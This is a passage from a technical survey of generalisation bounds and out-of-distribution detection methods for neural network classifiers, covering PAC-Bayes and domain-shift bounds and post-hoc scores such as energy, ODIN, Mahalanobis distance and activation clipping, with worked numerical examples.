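| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% (2022) | 44.6% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

The earlier bound for MNIST applies to a network with random weights, while the one for CIFAR-100 applies to a compressed network and is barely below the 99% error of guessing. Still, progress has been fast. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Göring and colleagues obtained an error bound of 23.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier whose measured error was 20.9%.

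The Hoeffding bound is lower than the other two bounds in every row. For anyone who has 10,000 labelled test images and only wants a guarantee, the test set is the better choice. The more elaborate bounds are useful when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, or when the aim is to explain why a network generalises.

Language models have far more parameters, but several recent bounds for them are informative because they count only what training changed. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify models that judge whether another model's answers are safe, in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They start from an existing safety model with eight billion parameters and train a tiny add-on, which takes up 80 bits in its smallest version. The base model adds nothing to the description length as long as it doesn't depend on the data used for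 the bound. With 10,000 examples, the compression formula above would add 5.4 percentage points to the training error for 80 bits, and 14.2 points for the 576 bits that an earlier way of storing the same add-on took.

Similar bounds can be computed for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a large add-on first and then transferred what it had learned to a tiny one. The bound remains valid because it depends only on the final model, however much searching went into finding it. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of the measured ones.

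A language model trained from scratch has no base model to subtract. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the training run that produced it. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, a "teacher" trained on real data picks some of them, and the code records only the picks. The closer the two models are, the fewer bits each pick takes. The resulting bounds on how well the student predicts the next piece of text get tighter as models and datasets grow together, and they are the best so far for models with billions of parameters. But they apply to the student, not to a model trained in the normal way.

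All these guarantees are for new examples from the same source. For a safety judge, Lamb and colleagues say this means that the supervised model, its system prompt, its method of choosing words and the mix of user requests must all stay the same between certification and use. If a change to any of these alters the distribution of the judge's inputs, the bound must be recomputed.

### Moving to another distribution

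The change-of-measure inequality bounds the error under a deployment distribution Q by a ratio of probabilities, which is infinite if Q produces anything that P never does. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced the ratio with a distance that is always finite. Let H be the family of networks under consideration. Then for every f in H,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d(P, Q) + λ.

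The distance d(P, Q) compares how often two networks disagree under P and under Q, for the pair in H where the difference is largest:

d(P, Q) = max |Pr_P(g(x) ≠ h(x)) − Pr_Q(g(x) ≠ h(x))|, over all g and h in H.

The last term is the smallest total error that a single network in H can achieve on the two distributions together:

λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)], over all h in H.

To prove the bound, let h* be the network that achieves this minimum. Whenever f is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree under Q. That rate is at most d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Two networks can't disagree when both are right, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

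A developer can estimate R_P(f) from labelled examples of the training source. Estimating d(P, Q) requires only unlabelled inputs from both sources, but for neural networks nobody can search through all pairs g and h, so people use approximations. Checking λ requires labels from Q.

For example, suppose every photo after deployment has a yellow corner pixel, and H contains only networks that ignore that pixel. The website might keep the labels "cat" and "dog" as they are, or it might swap them, so that f is wrong on every photo it used to get right. The unlabelled photos are identical in both cases, so R_P(f) and d(P, Q) are too, and only λ differs. A larger H doesn't solve the problem, because if H also contained a network that swaps its answers when the corner pixel is yellow, λ could be zero in both cases, but d(P, Q) would rise to 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

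Illegal inputs raise λ. If 5% of uploads are aeroplanes, every network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is wrong on them, so λ is at least 5%, and the developer can't confirm that figure until someone looks at the photos. Some guarantees let the classifier abstain, and so need weaker assumptions. The bound doesn't help with a single photo either. If Q produces only that photo, and H contains two networks that disagree on it but almost never disagree under P, then d(P, Q) is close to 1.

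Labels from Q make the problem easy again. Zhu and colleagues point out that if nobody used those labels to choose the model, the description-length penalty disappears, leaving a Hoeffding bound on the error under Q. Göring and colleagues did much the same with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos for the ImageNet classes. They certified an error of at most 43.0% and measured 37.5%, a gap of 5.5 points instead of 2.2. The smaller sample, about 2,000 labelled images instead of 10,000, is enough to explain the wider gap, though they attribute it to the harder setting.

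### Dividing a network into regions

One way to get a bound that varies with the input is to divide the inputs into groups and bound the error in each. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) uses the network itself to define the groups. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function. All inputs with the same pattern form a group called a linear activation region.

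If N_i training examples fall in region i, Hoeffding's inequality suggests the bound

error in region i ≤ training error in region i + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N_i)).

The logarithm contains a 2 because this version limits deviations in both directions. With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 9.6 percentage points for a region with 200 training examples, 136 points for a region with one, and infinite for a region with none. In deep networks, nearly every test input falls in a region with no training examples.

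Ji and colleagues therefore let regions borrow examples from each other. They count the ReLUs whose on/off states differ between two regions and give the pair a weight that falls as this number rises:

k(i, j) = exp(−(number of differing ReLUs)² / (2ρ²)).

The constant ρ sets how far the borrowing reaches. Region i's density, p_i, is the weighted number of training examples around it, scaled so that the densities of all regions sum to 1. Its smoothed error is a weighted average of the training errors, with nearby regions counting most. The bound is then

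smoothed error of region i + (1/p_i) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the size of the whole training set. As training examples thin out around an input, p_i falls and the bound grows. Unlike a test-set bound, it can rank two photos.

The bound is not a usable ceiling on the error. With M ReLUs there are 2^M patterns, so the average density is 1/2^M and most of the bounds are extremely large. Ji and colleagues take the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable. The bound also applies to the smoothed error, which can differ from the region's own error no matter how much data one collects. Finally, the underlying inequality assumes that the network was chosen without using the examples, but these are the examples it was trained on. The score therefore has a theoretical motivation, but it has to be judged by how well it works in practice.

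To test it, they trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each. For practical reasons, they used only the last layer of ReLUs. They chose ρ and δ by how well the score found misclassified images in held-out ID data, so no OOD images influenced the settings. Then they discarded the test images with the highest bounds and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over 1,000 thresholds.

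For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 90.4%, which is the paper's reported gain of up to 20 points. The 90.4% was measured on ID images and is an average over thresholds, including some that discard most of the images, so it doesn't correspond to any particular rejection rate. Any sensible method of discarding doubtful images gives most of this gain. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave 89.9%, and entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probability over the classes, gave 89.5%. For ResNet50, entropy did better than the region bound (91.6% against 90.2%).

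The region bound did somewhat better at detecting OOD images. With ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD images, its AUROC was 0.915, against 0.858 for entropy. Averaged over all combinations, its AUROC was 0.007 below that of the best method for each combination, while entropy's was 0.025 below. When Ji and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the bound tended to be lower for mammals and vehicles, which resemble CIFAR-10 classes, than for other classes. A detector based on this score will therefore miss illegal inputs that look like legal ones.

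Estimating a network's accuracy on one input from its neighbours assumes that a network which is right on one input is usually right on similar ones. A low test error doesn't guarantee this. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that a network can classify all its training and test data correctly and still be unstable on nearly half of them, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the input changes the answer. In the construction, nearly half of the data lie on the corners of a cube in n dimensions, and the network gives one answer inside the cube and another outside. A small random change to a corner point leaves it inside the cube with probability only 1/2ⁿ. A second network with the same weights and almost the same biases uses a slightly larger cube and doesn't have this instability, but no score on the data distinguishes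 the two networks.

The theorem also covers networks that are stable on all the training and test data but fail on future samples, and avoiding this may require a dataset whose size grows exponentially with n. The theorem uses specially constructed distributions, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces unstable networks. But it does show that a certificate for a single input needs an assumption that doesn't follow from low error alone.

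### Refitting with every possible label

Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) takes a different approach and makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The idea is to check how strongly the training data determine the label of a new input x. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the procedure:

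1. Add x to the training set with the first possible label.
2. Refit the model and record the probability that it now gives to that label.
3. Repeat this for every other label.
4. Divide the recorded probabilities by their sum, K, so that they add up to 1. These are the predictions.
5. Use ln K as the reliability score. A high value means an unreliable prediction.

Suppose the new input is an ordinary cat photo. After refitting with the label "cat", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. After refitting with "dog", it gives "dog" only 0.05, because thousands of similar training photos have the label "cat". The sum is 1.04 and the score is 0.04. For an aeroplane photo, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, since few training photos contradict either label. The sum is 1.85 and the score is 0.62, close to the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69.

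The score ln K is called the regret. It is the difference between the learner's log-loss and that of a hypothetical competitor, the "genie", where log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. The genie knows the right label of x but must use a model from the same family, fitted to the training data and x together. The pNML prediction makes the regret the same for every possible label, and any other prediction would have a larger regret for at least one of them.

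Bibas and colleagues call the regret a "generalization error". In a 2024 thesis, *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, Bibas uses the term both for the regret and for the log-loss on one test input. Neither quantity is R_P(f), so the regret's ability to flag an individual input doesn't contradict the argument that R_P(f) can't.

Refitting a deep network for every input and label would be far too slow. Bibas and colleagues keep the features fixed, refit only the last layer, and derive a formula that avoids even that:

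regret = ln Σ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢᵗ (1 − pᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the network's ordinary softmax probability for class i, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual the input's features are. t is small when the features point in directions where the training features vary a lot, and close to 1 when they point in directions the training data hardly cover. For softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the regret is 0.03 when t = 0.1 and 0.32 when t = 0.9.

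A weakness of the same formula is that the regret may be low when the network is extremely confident, even if it is confident that an aeroplane is a cat. With t = 0.5, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give a regret of 0.16, but probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 give only 0.01. In a demonstration on measurements of iris flowers, Bibas and colleagues found low regret in two corners of the plot that contained no training data, because both were far from the boundary between the classes.

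The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover illegal inputs such as aeroplanes, because it compares the learner with a "genie", a hypothetical learner that knows which label on the list is right, and no label on the list is right for an illegal input. Even for a legal input, low regret means only that the learner does almost as well as the genie, whose model may be poor.

Bibas and colleagues evaluated the method on 74 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and it improved on existing detectors for nearly all of them. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 with house numbers as the OOD images, AUROC rose from 0.826 with the largest softmax probability to 0.962 with the method. The improvement over stronger detectors was smaller, for example from 0.973 to 0.984 over one that compares correlations between features. The largest gain in the paper, 69.4 points, was on images of random noise, which several other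 methods also detect perfectly.

Bibas and colleagues rescaled all feature vectors to length 1, a step that doesn't come from the theory. They did this because OOD images tended to have shorter feature vectors. Shorter vectors give lower regret, which would have made those images look more reliable.

### Robots that exceed their bound

A bound for P can also help detect when inputs no longer come from P. If a network's error after deployment is clearly higher than the bound allows, either the training sample was unlucky or the inputs now come from a different distribution. Farid, Veer and Majumdar use this reasoning in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* to detect when a robot has left the conditions it was trained for.

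They first train a control policy, the rule that turns camera or depth images into movements. Each attempt at the task has a cost between 0 and 1, and a PAC-Bayes bound B limits the average cost under training conditions with probability 1 − δ. The robot then makes n attempts in a new place, with an average cost of C. If conditions are no harder than in training, the probability of an average cost this high is at most

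exp(−2n(C − B)²), when C is larger than B.

This is Hoeffding's inequality again, with B in place of the unknown average cost. The detector reports a change if the result is below 0.05. A second version subtracts B and a Hoeffding allowance from C and reports a change if the difference is positive, which limits the total probability of a false alarm to 5%.

In one simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs from 500 training examples. A failed grasp cost 1, a successful one cost 0, and the bound on the expected cost was 0.10. Five failures in ten attempts are enough for the first version to detect a change, since the average cost is then 0.4 above the bound and exp(−20 × 0.4²) is 0.04. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, both versions detected the change after about four attempts.

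The method rarely reports changes that don't affect the task. In another simulation, Farid and colleagues had a drone fly between obstacles in a new arrangement that was no harder than the training ones. A detector based on the largest softmax probability reported a change in 95.7% of trials, one based on the largest logit in 50.9%, and the bound-based detectors in 0.1%. Bound-based detectors can also pick up changes that the input doesn't show. With a real drone, they detected a fan's wind of about 5 metres per second, which doesn't appear in the policy's depth images.

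The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. When Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the real obstacles, the average cost over ten flights was too low to trigger either version of the detector. The robot also has to fail before the detector can react, and someone or something has to measure the cost, which is easy for a dropped mug but harder for a misread X-ray.

One attempt is never enough to get below 0.05. With the mug bound of 0.10, a single complete failure gives exp(−2 × 0.9²), or 0.20, while two failures in two attempts give 0.04.

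## How do detectors score an input with a trained classifier?

The robots in Farid and colleagues' experiments have to fail before anyone can detect a change. Most OOD detectors instead work on one input at a time, before anyone knows whether the prediction is right. The most widely used ones are post-hoc, meaning that they take a classifier somebody has already trained and leave it as it is. They all follow the same steps:

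1. Run the input through the classifier.
2. Compute a score from the logits, from the features, or from both.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. Return the classifier's label if the score is below the threshold, and reject the input otherwise.

Developers usually set the threshold using only ID data, so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. The miss rate is then unknown, because it depends on which OOD inputs the detector receives.

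The detectors differ in step 2. *SABRE* (2026), a method for choosing between detectors, divides their scores into those based on the classifier's response and those based on the geometry of its features.

### The largest softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax probability. The detector rejects an input if this probability is low. Classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so the score often works, even though the probability can be badly misleading.

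Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST digits. On average, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. A developer who rejected everything below 50% would have accepted at least 82% of the noise images, since the average could not otherwise be so high. The probabilities still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits got even higher ones. A detector only has to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs, so developers set the threshold from scores measured on ID data instead of choosing a probability that seems safe.

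The same score also separates correctly classified test images from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This is useful if the aim is to avoid errors of any kind, but it means a low probability doesn't distinguish a badly written 7 from something that isn't a digit.

A classifier's largest predicted probability is worse at detecting new data when they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The network's largest probability separated words in the newspaper from words in blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

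### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one input has logits (10, 5, 5) for three classes and another has (5, 0, 0), both get the same probabilities, because subtracting 5 from every logit doesn't change the differences. The logit for "cat", the first class, is twice as large for the first input, but the largest softmax probability is the same for both.

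| Logits | Largest probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 10 | −10.0 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 5 | −5.0 |

The energy in the last column comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

E(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to minus that logit. High energy means an unusual input. The three scores in the table are related by

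ln(largest probability) = E(x) + largest logit.

For the first input, the energy plus the top logit is −10.013 + 10 = −0.013, and exp(−0.013) gives a top softmax probability of 0.987. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector could use.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a photo of a house number 0.99, but the images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using energy instead of the largest probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers.

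Training tends to give familiar inputs low energy but doesn't guarantee it, so developers have to check each network. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes down the energy of ID examples. However, adding the same number to all of an input's logits lowers its energy by that number without changing its probabilities, and therefore its loss. Two networks can thus give identical probabilities for every possible input and have very different energies.

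The negative of the largest logit is an even simpler score, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends for classifiers with many classes. Suppose two of ImageNet's dog breeds look almost the same and a photo gets a logit of 10 for both, with all other logits near zero. The largest probability is then below 0.5, which suggests an OOD input, but the largest logit is still 10. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises this score for ignoring the other classes, and reports that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates ID from OOD inputs better.

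### Temperature and small changes to the input

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but made two changes. Their detector, ODIN, first divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

T is 1 in ordinary softmax, and Liang and colleagues used values such as 1,000. For a large T, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T, so the largest probability is approximately

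(1/K) · (1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T).

At temperature T = 1, the score depends mainly on the logits of the top class and the classes closest to it, while at T = 1,000 it depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. Raising the temperature doesn't help with the inputs in the table above, because the top logit is 3.33 above the average for both.

ODIN's other change is to the input. It moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the probability of the predicted class:

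x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln p_ŷ(x; T)).

Here ŷ is the predicted class and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. ODIN changes the image slightly to make the classifier more confident, whereas an adversarial attack uses similar changes to make it wrong. The scores of ID and OOD images both go up, but the gap between the two groups widens. If the detector accepts the image, the system classifies the original image, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

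With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier when the OOD images were cropped ImageNet photos. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell less with shrunken ImageNet photos, from 82.5% to 58.2%, and stayed at 100% with random noise.

These results also relied on OOD examples. Liang and colleagues chose the parameters using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. A developer who doesn't know what the illegal inputs will look like can't do this, and would probably get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

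### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a classifier made of ReLUs becomes more certain as inputs move away from its training data in almost every direction.

The proof uses the linear activation regions that Ji and colleagues used for their bound. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number s. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so from some point on, sx stays in the same region. Inside that region every logit is a straight-line function of s. Suppose the two logits are

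"cat": 3s + 1 and "dog": 2s + 4.

The difference is s − 3. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 at s = 3 and 0.999 at s = 10, and the probability tends to 1 as s grows. The same happens whenever one class has a steeper slope than all the others.

The theorem has three main conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which allows convolutions, skip connections and max or average pooling but rules out transformers, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear. No two classes may have identical slopes in every direction within a linear region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The inputs must also be unbounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It applies better to unbounded measurements, such as a sensor reading that someone entered in the wrong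 unit.

Raising the temperature only means that the probability gets close to 1 at a larger s. With T = 1,000, "cat" in the example reaches a probability of 0.999 at s ≈ 6,910 instead of s ≈ 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques based on the classifier's output can't identify these inputs. Whether the energy score fails too depends on the slopes. In the example, the energy is about −61 at s = 20, so the input looks extremely familiar. If all the slopes were negative, the energy would rise with s and a detector could reject the input.

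Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this kind of overconfidence. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from the data, all these terms approach zero, so the logits do too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues describe proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

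### Distance to the nearest class

The logits are computed from the features by one linear layer, so along these rays they can only grow if the features grow too. A detector can therefore look for inputs whose features are far from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary in each direction:

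1. Compute the features φ(x) of every training image.
2. For each class i, average them to get the class mean μᵢ.
3. Subtract from each feature vector its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix C from all the differences together.
4. For a new input, compute dᵢ(x) = (φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ) for every class.
5. Use the smallest dᵢ(x) as the score.

Suppose there are only two features. The cat mean is (0, 0), the dog mean is (10, 0), and within each class the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, with no correlation. The formula then reduces to

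dᵢ(x) = (difference in feature 1)²/4 + (difference in feature 2)²/0.25.

| Features of the input | Ordinary distance from the cat mean | d for "cat" | d for "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 41 | 16 |

The input at (0, 2) is closer to the cat mean than (3, 0) in Euclidean distance, but it is much more unusual because cats and dogs hardly vary in the second feature. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of ID inputs have a score below 6, so a detector with that threshold accepts (3, 0) and rejects (0, 2). The second feature doesn't help to tell cats from dogs, so the best classifier for these two classes would ignore it and give (0, 2) a "cat" probability above 0.99999.

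The method assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify these assumptions by pointing out that a classifier built on them has the same form as a softmax layer. This makes the assumptions plausible, but a softmax layer can also fit features that don't satisfy them.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the OOD images. FPR95 was 67.5% for the largest softmax probability, 13.5% for ODIN and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 fell to 3.6% only after they added an input perturbation like ODIN's and combined the distances from several layers. Most later work uses only the features of the last inner layer.

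### What goes wrong with the Gaussian fit

The Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and poorly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD photos from which its makers removed ID images. The more accurate classifier, SwinV2-B, had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while the other, a vision transformer with slightly lower accuracy, had 31.3%.

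They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, all vectors should have nearly the same length. The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors vary far more, both within and between classes, while those of the other network are roughly what a Gaussian would produce. With SwinV2-B, the detector gives low scores to inputs with short feature vectors, whether they are ID or OOD, and so accepts them. This also explains failures on seemingly easy inputs. A plain black image activates the network weakly, so its feature vector is short and the detector can accept it as normal.

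Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. On SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. More than a tenth of that gain came from one network with an unusual training method, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, but 41 of the 44 classifiers improved. Two of the three that didn't improve already had well-behaved feature lengths. On SwinV2-B, the original score failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic noise images, and the new one failed none.

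Normalisation also discards the length of the feature vector. Along the rays in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the features grow without limit, and so does the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The normalised features converge to a single point, which might be close to a class mean. The noise tests suggest that this loss matters less for images than the problem normalisation solves, but it could matter for inputs whose values have no upper limit.

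### Distance to stored examples

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its detector stores the normalised features of every training image. It scores a new input by normalising its features and measuring their distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. The paper uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. A larger k makes the score depend less on a single odd training image.

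For a CIFAR-10 classifier and five OOD datasets, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 38.0% for energy. The Mahalanobis score was much better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photos of places (83.5% against 47.8%). The Mahalanobis features in this comparison were not normalised. Müller and Hein later found that with normalisation, the Mahalanobis score outperforms nearest neighbours on ImageNet.

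Storage is the main practical difference. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 512 features and 50,000 training images, so a nearest-neighbour detector stores 25.6 million numbers, while a detector that uses the ten class means and the covariance matrix stores about 267,000. Sun and colleagues report that software can search even billions of stored vectors quickly, but someone has to maintain the collection.

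Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, group the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. The score counts how many of a new input's values fall outside these ranges, using the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class. A score of 0 means that all the input's values fall within the ranges of at least one cluster in that class.

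All these detectors depend on which training images are in the reference set. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) notes that a different sample from the same source would give different class means, which could change the decision on an input near the threshold. The problem is worst for rare classes, whose means come from few examples.

### Combining features and logits

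In the two-feature example, the input at (0, 2) was unusual in a direction that had no effect on the classifier's logits. Real networks have many such directions, because the final layer usually turns a long list of features into a shorter list of logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that altered images drastically without changing their logits. The altered images looked like nothing in the training set, but the classifier still labelled them with high confidence.

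Distances that ignore the classes have the opposite weakness. They can miss an unfamiliar plant or animal whose features vary in the usual ways but don't fit any class well. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the two kinds of evidence:

1. Find the main directions in which the training features vary.
2. For a new input, measure the length r(x) of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions.
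3. Multiply r(x) by a constant a, chosen so that the average of a·r(x) over training images equals the average of their largest logits.
4. Treat a·r(x) as the logit of an extra class, "none of these", and apply softmax to the longer list. The probability of the extra class is the score.

This gives the same ranking as

a·r(x) + E(x),

so ViM is the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. For logits of (10, 5, 5) and a virtual logit of 4, the extra class gets a probability of 0.002. If the virtual logit is 12, the probability rises to 0.88, although the original three logits are the same. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.909 for one ImageNet classifier on four OOD datasets, against 0.866 for the best earlier score.

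*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how close the input is to a decision boundary and how consistent the predictions are when the image is transformed. It targets adversarial inputs, which can change the classifier's behaviour while leaving one signal looking normal. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 15 post-hoc methods on such inputs, but the attacks tested were not designed to evade it.

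### Clipping and rescaling activations

Other methods keep the energy score but change the features used to compute it. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports that OOD images often produce very large values in a few units of the last hidden layer, while ID images activate the units more evenly. A few large values can be enough to produce a large logit.

ReAct caps every feature at a value c and then computes the logits and energy as usual. Suppose the cat logit is the sum of three features, which are (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) for a cat photo and (0.1, 0.1, 6.0) for an aeroplane. The cat logit is then 2.4 for the cat photo and 6.2 for the aeroplane, so the aeroplane scores higher. With c = 1, the cat photo's logit is still 2.4 and the aeroplane's falls to 1.2.

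For an ImageNet classifier, clipping at the 90th percentile of ID activations reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%, but clipping at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.6%. Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they didn't need examples of the real OOD data. Clipping also reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by using the original features to classify any input it accepts.

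Several later methods vary this idea:

- DICE keeps only the connections in the last layer that contribute most to the logits.
- ASH removes most of an input's activations and adjusts the rest, as *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes.
- SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), removes nothing and multiplies all of an input's features by one number, which it calculates from that input's activations. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.017 higher than that of ASH on near-OOD data and 0.003 higher on far-OOD data.
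- *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) applies a factor to the logits instead, namely the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest few. If only the largest one counts, the factor is 2.7 for the cat photo above and 1.03 for the aeroplane.
- *AdaSCALE* (2025) varies the strength of the scaling according to a first estimate of how unusual the input is.

These methods rely on an observed pattern in the activations that doesn't hold for every network. On Swin-B, a vision transformer, ASH had an AUROC of 0.165 and SCALE 0.285, so both usually ranked OOD images as more normal than ID ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines when a change to the features can be expected to improve the ranking.

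### Information lost in averaging

In many image classifiers, the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations for each channel, with one value for each part of the image. The network then averages each grid into a single feature. The grids (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both average to 2, although only the second contains a strong local response.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use the grids to adjust an existing score. They take the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel, clip extreme values as ReAct does, and add the results over all channels. They then multiply the existing score, usually the negative of the energy, by this total. The method helps when the total tends to be larger for ID inputs.

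Catalyst's main reported gains are relative reductions in FPR95 of 32.87% on CIFAR-10, 27.94% on CIFAR-100 and 22.25% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 21.9% with SCALE to 17.0% with Catalyst and ReAct together, a drop of about five percentage points. The improvement over SCALE was marginal when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from the similar images in CIFAR-100.

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second method, changes the features themselves by replacing each channel's average with either the channel's maximum or its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Any existing score can then be computed from the new features. On Swin-B, the standard-deviation version reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 69.1% to 37.2%. The reported gain of 25% is again relative, measured against the best earlier method's 49.6%.

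The version that uses the maximum reached only 66.7% on the same network. DAVIS works best with nearest neighbours on some networks and with SCALE on others, and the main results show the best combination for each network. A developer without OOD data to compare the combinations may not find the best one.

### What each score needs

All post-hoc detectors need some ID data to set the threshold, but they differ in how much other access they require and in what a high or low score means.

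| Score | Question it answers | Access needed for each input | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | Is one class much more probable than the rest? | Output probabilities | Nothing |
| Maximum logit, energy | Is there strong evidence for at least one class? | Logits | Nothing |
| ODIN | Does one class stand out, after a small change in its favour? | All weights, to compute the gradient | Examples for tuning ε |
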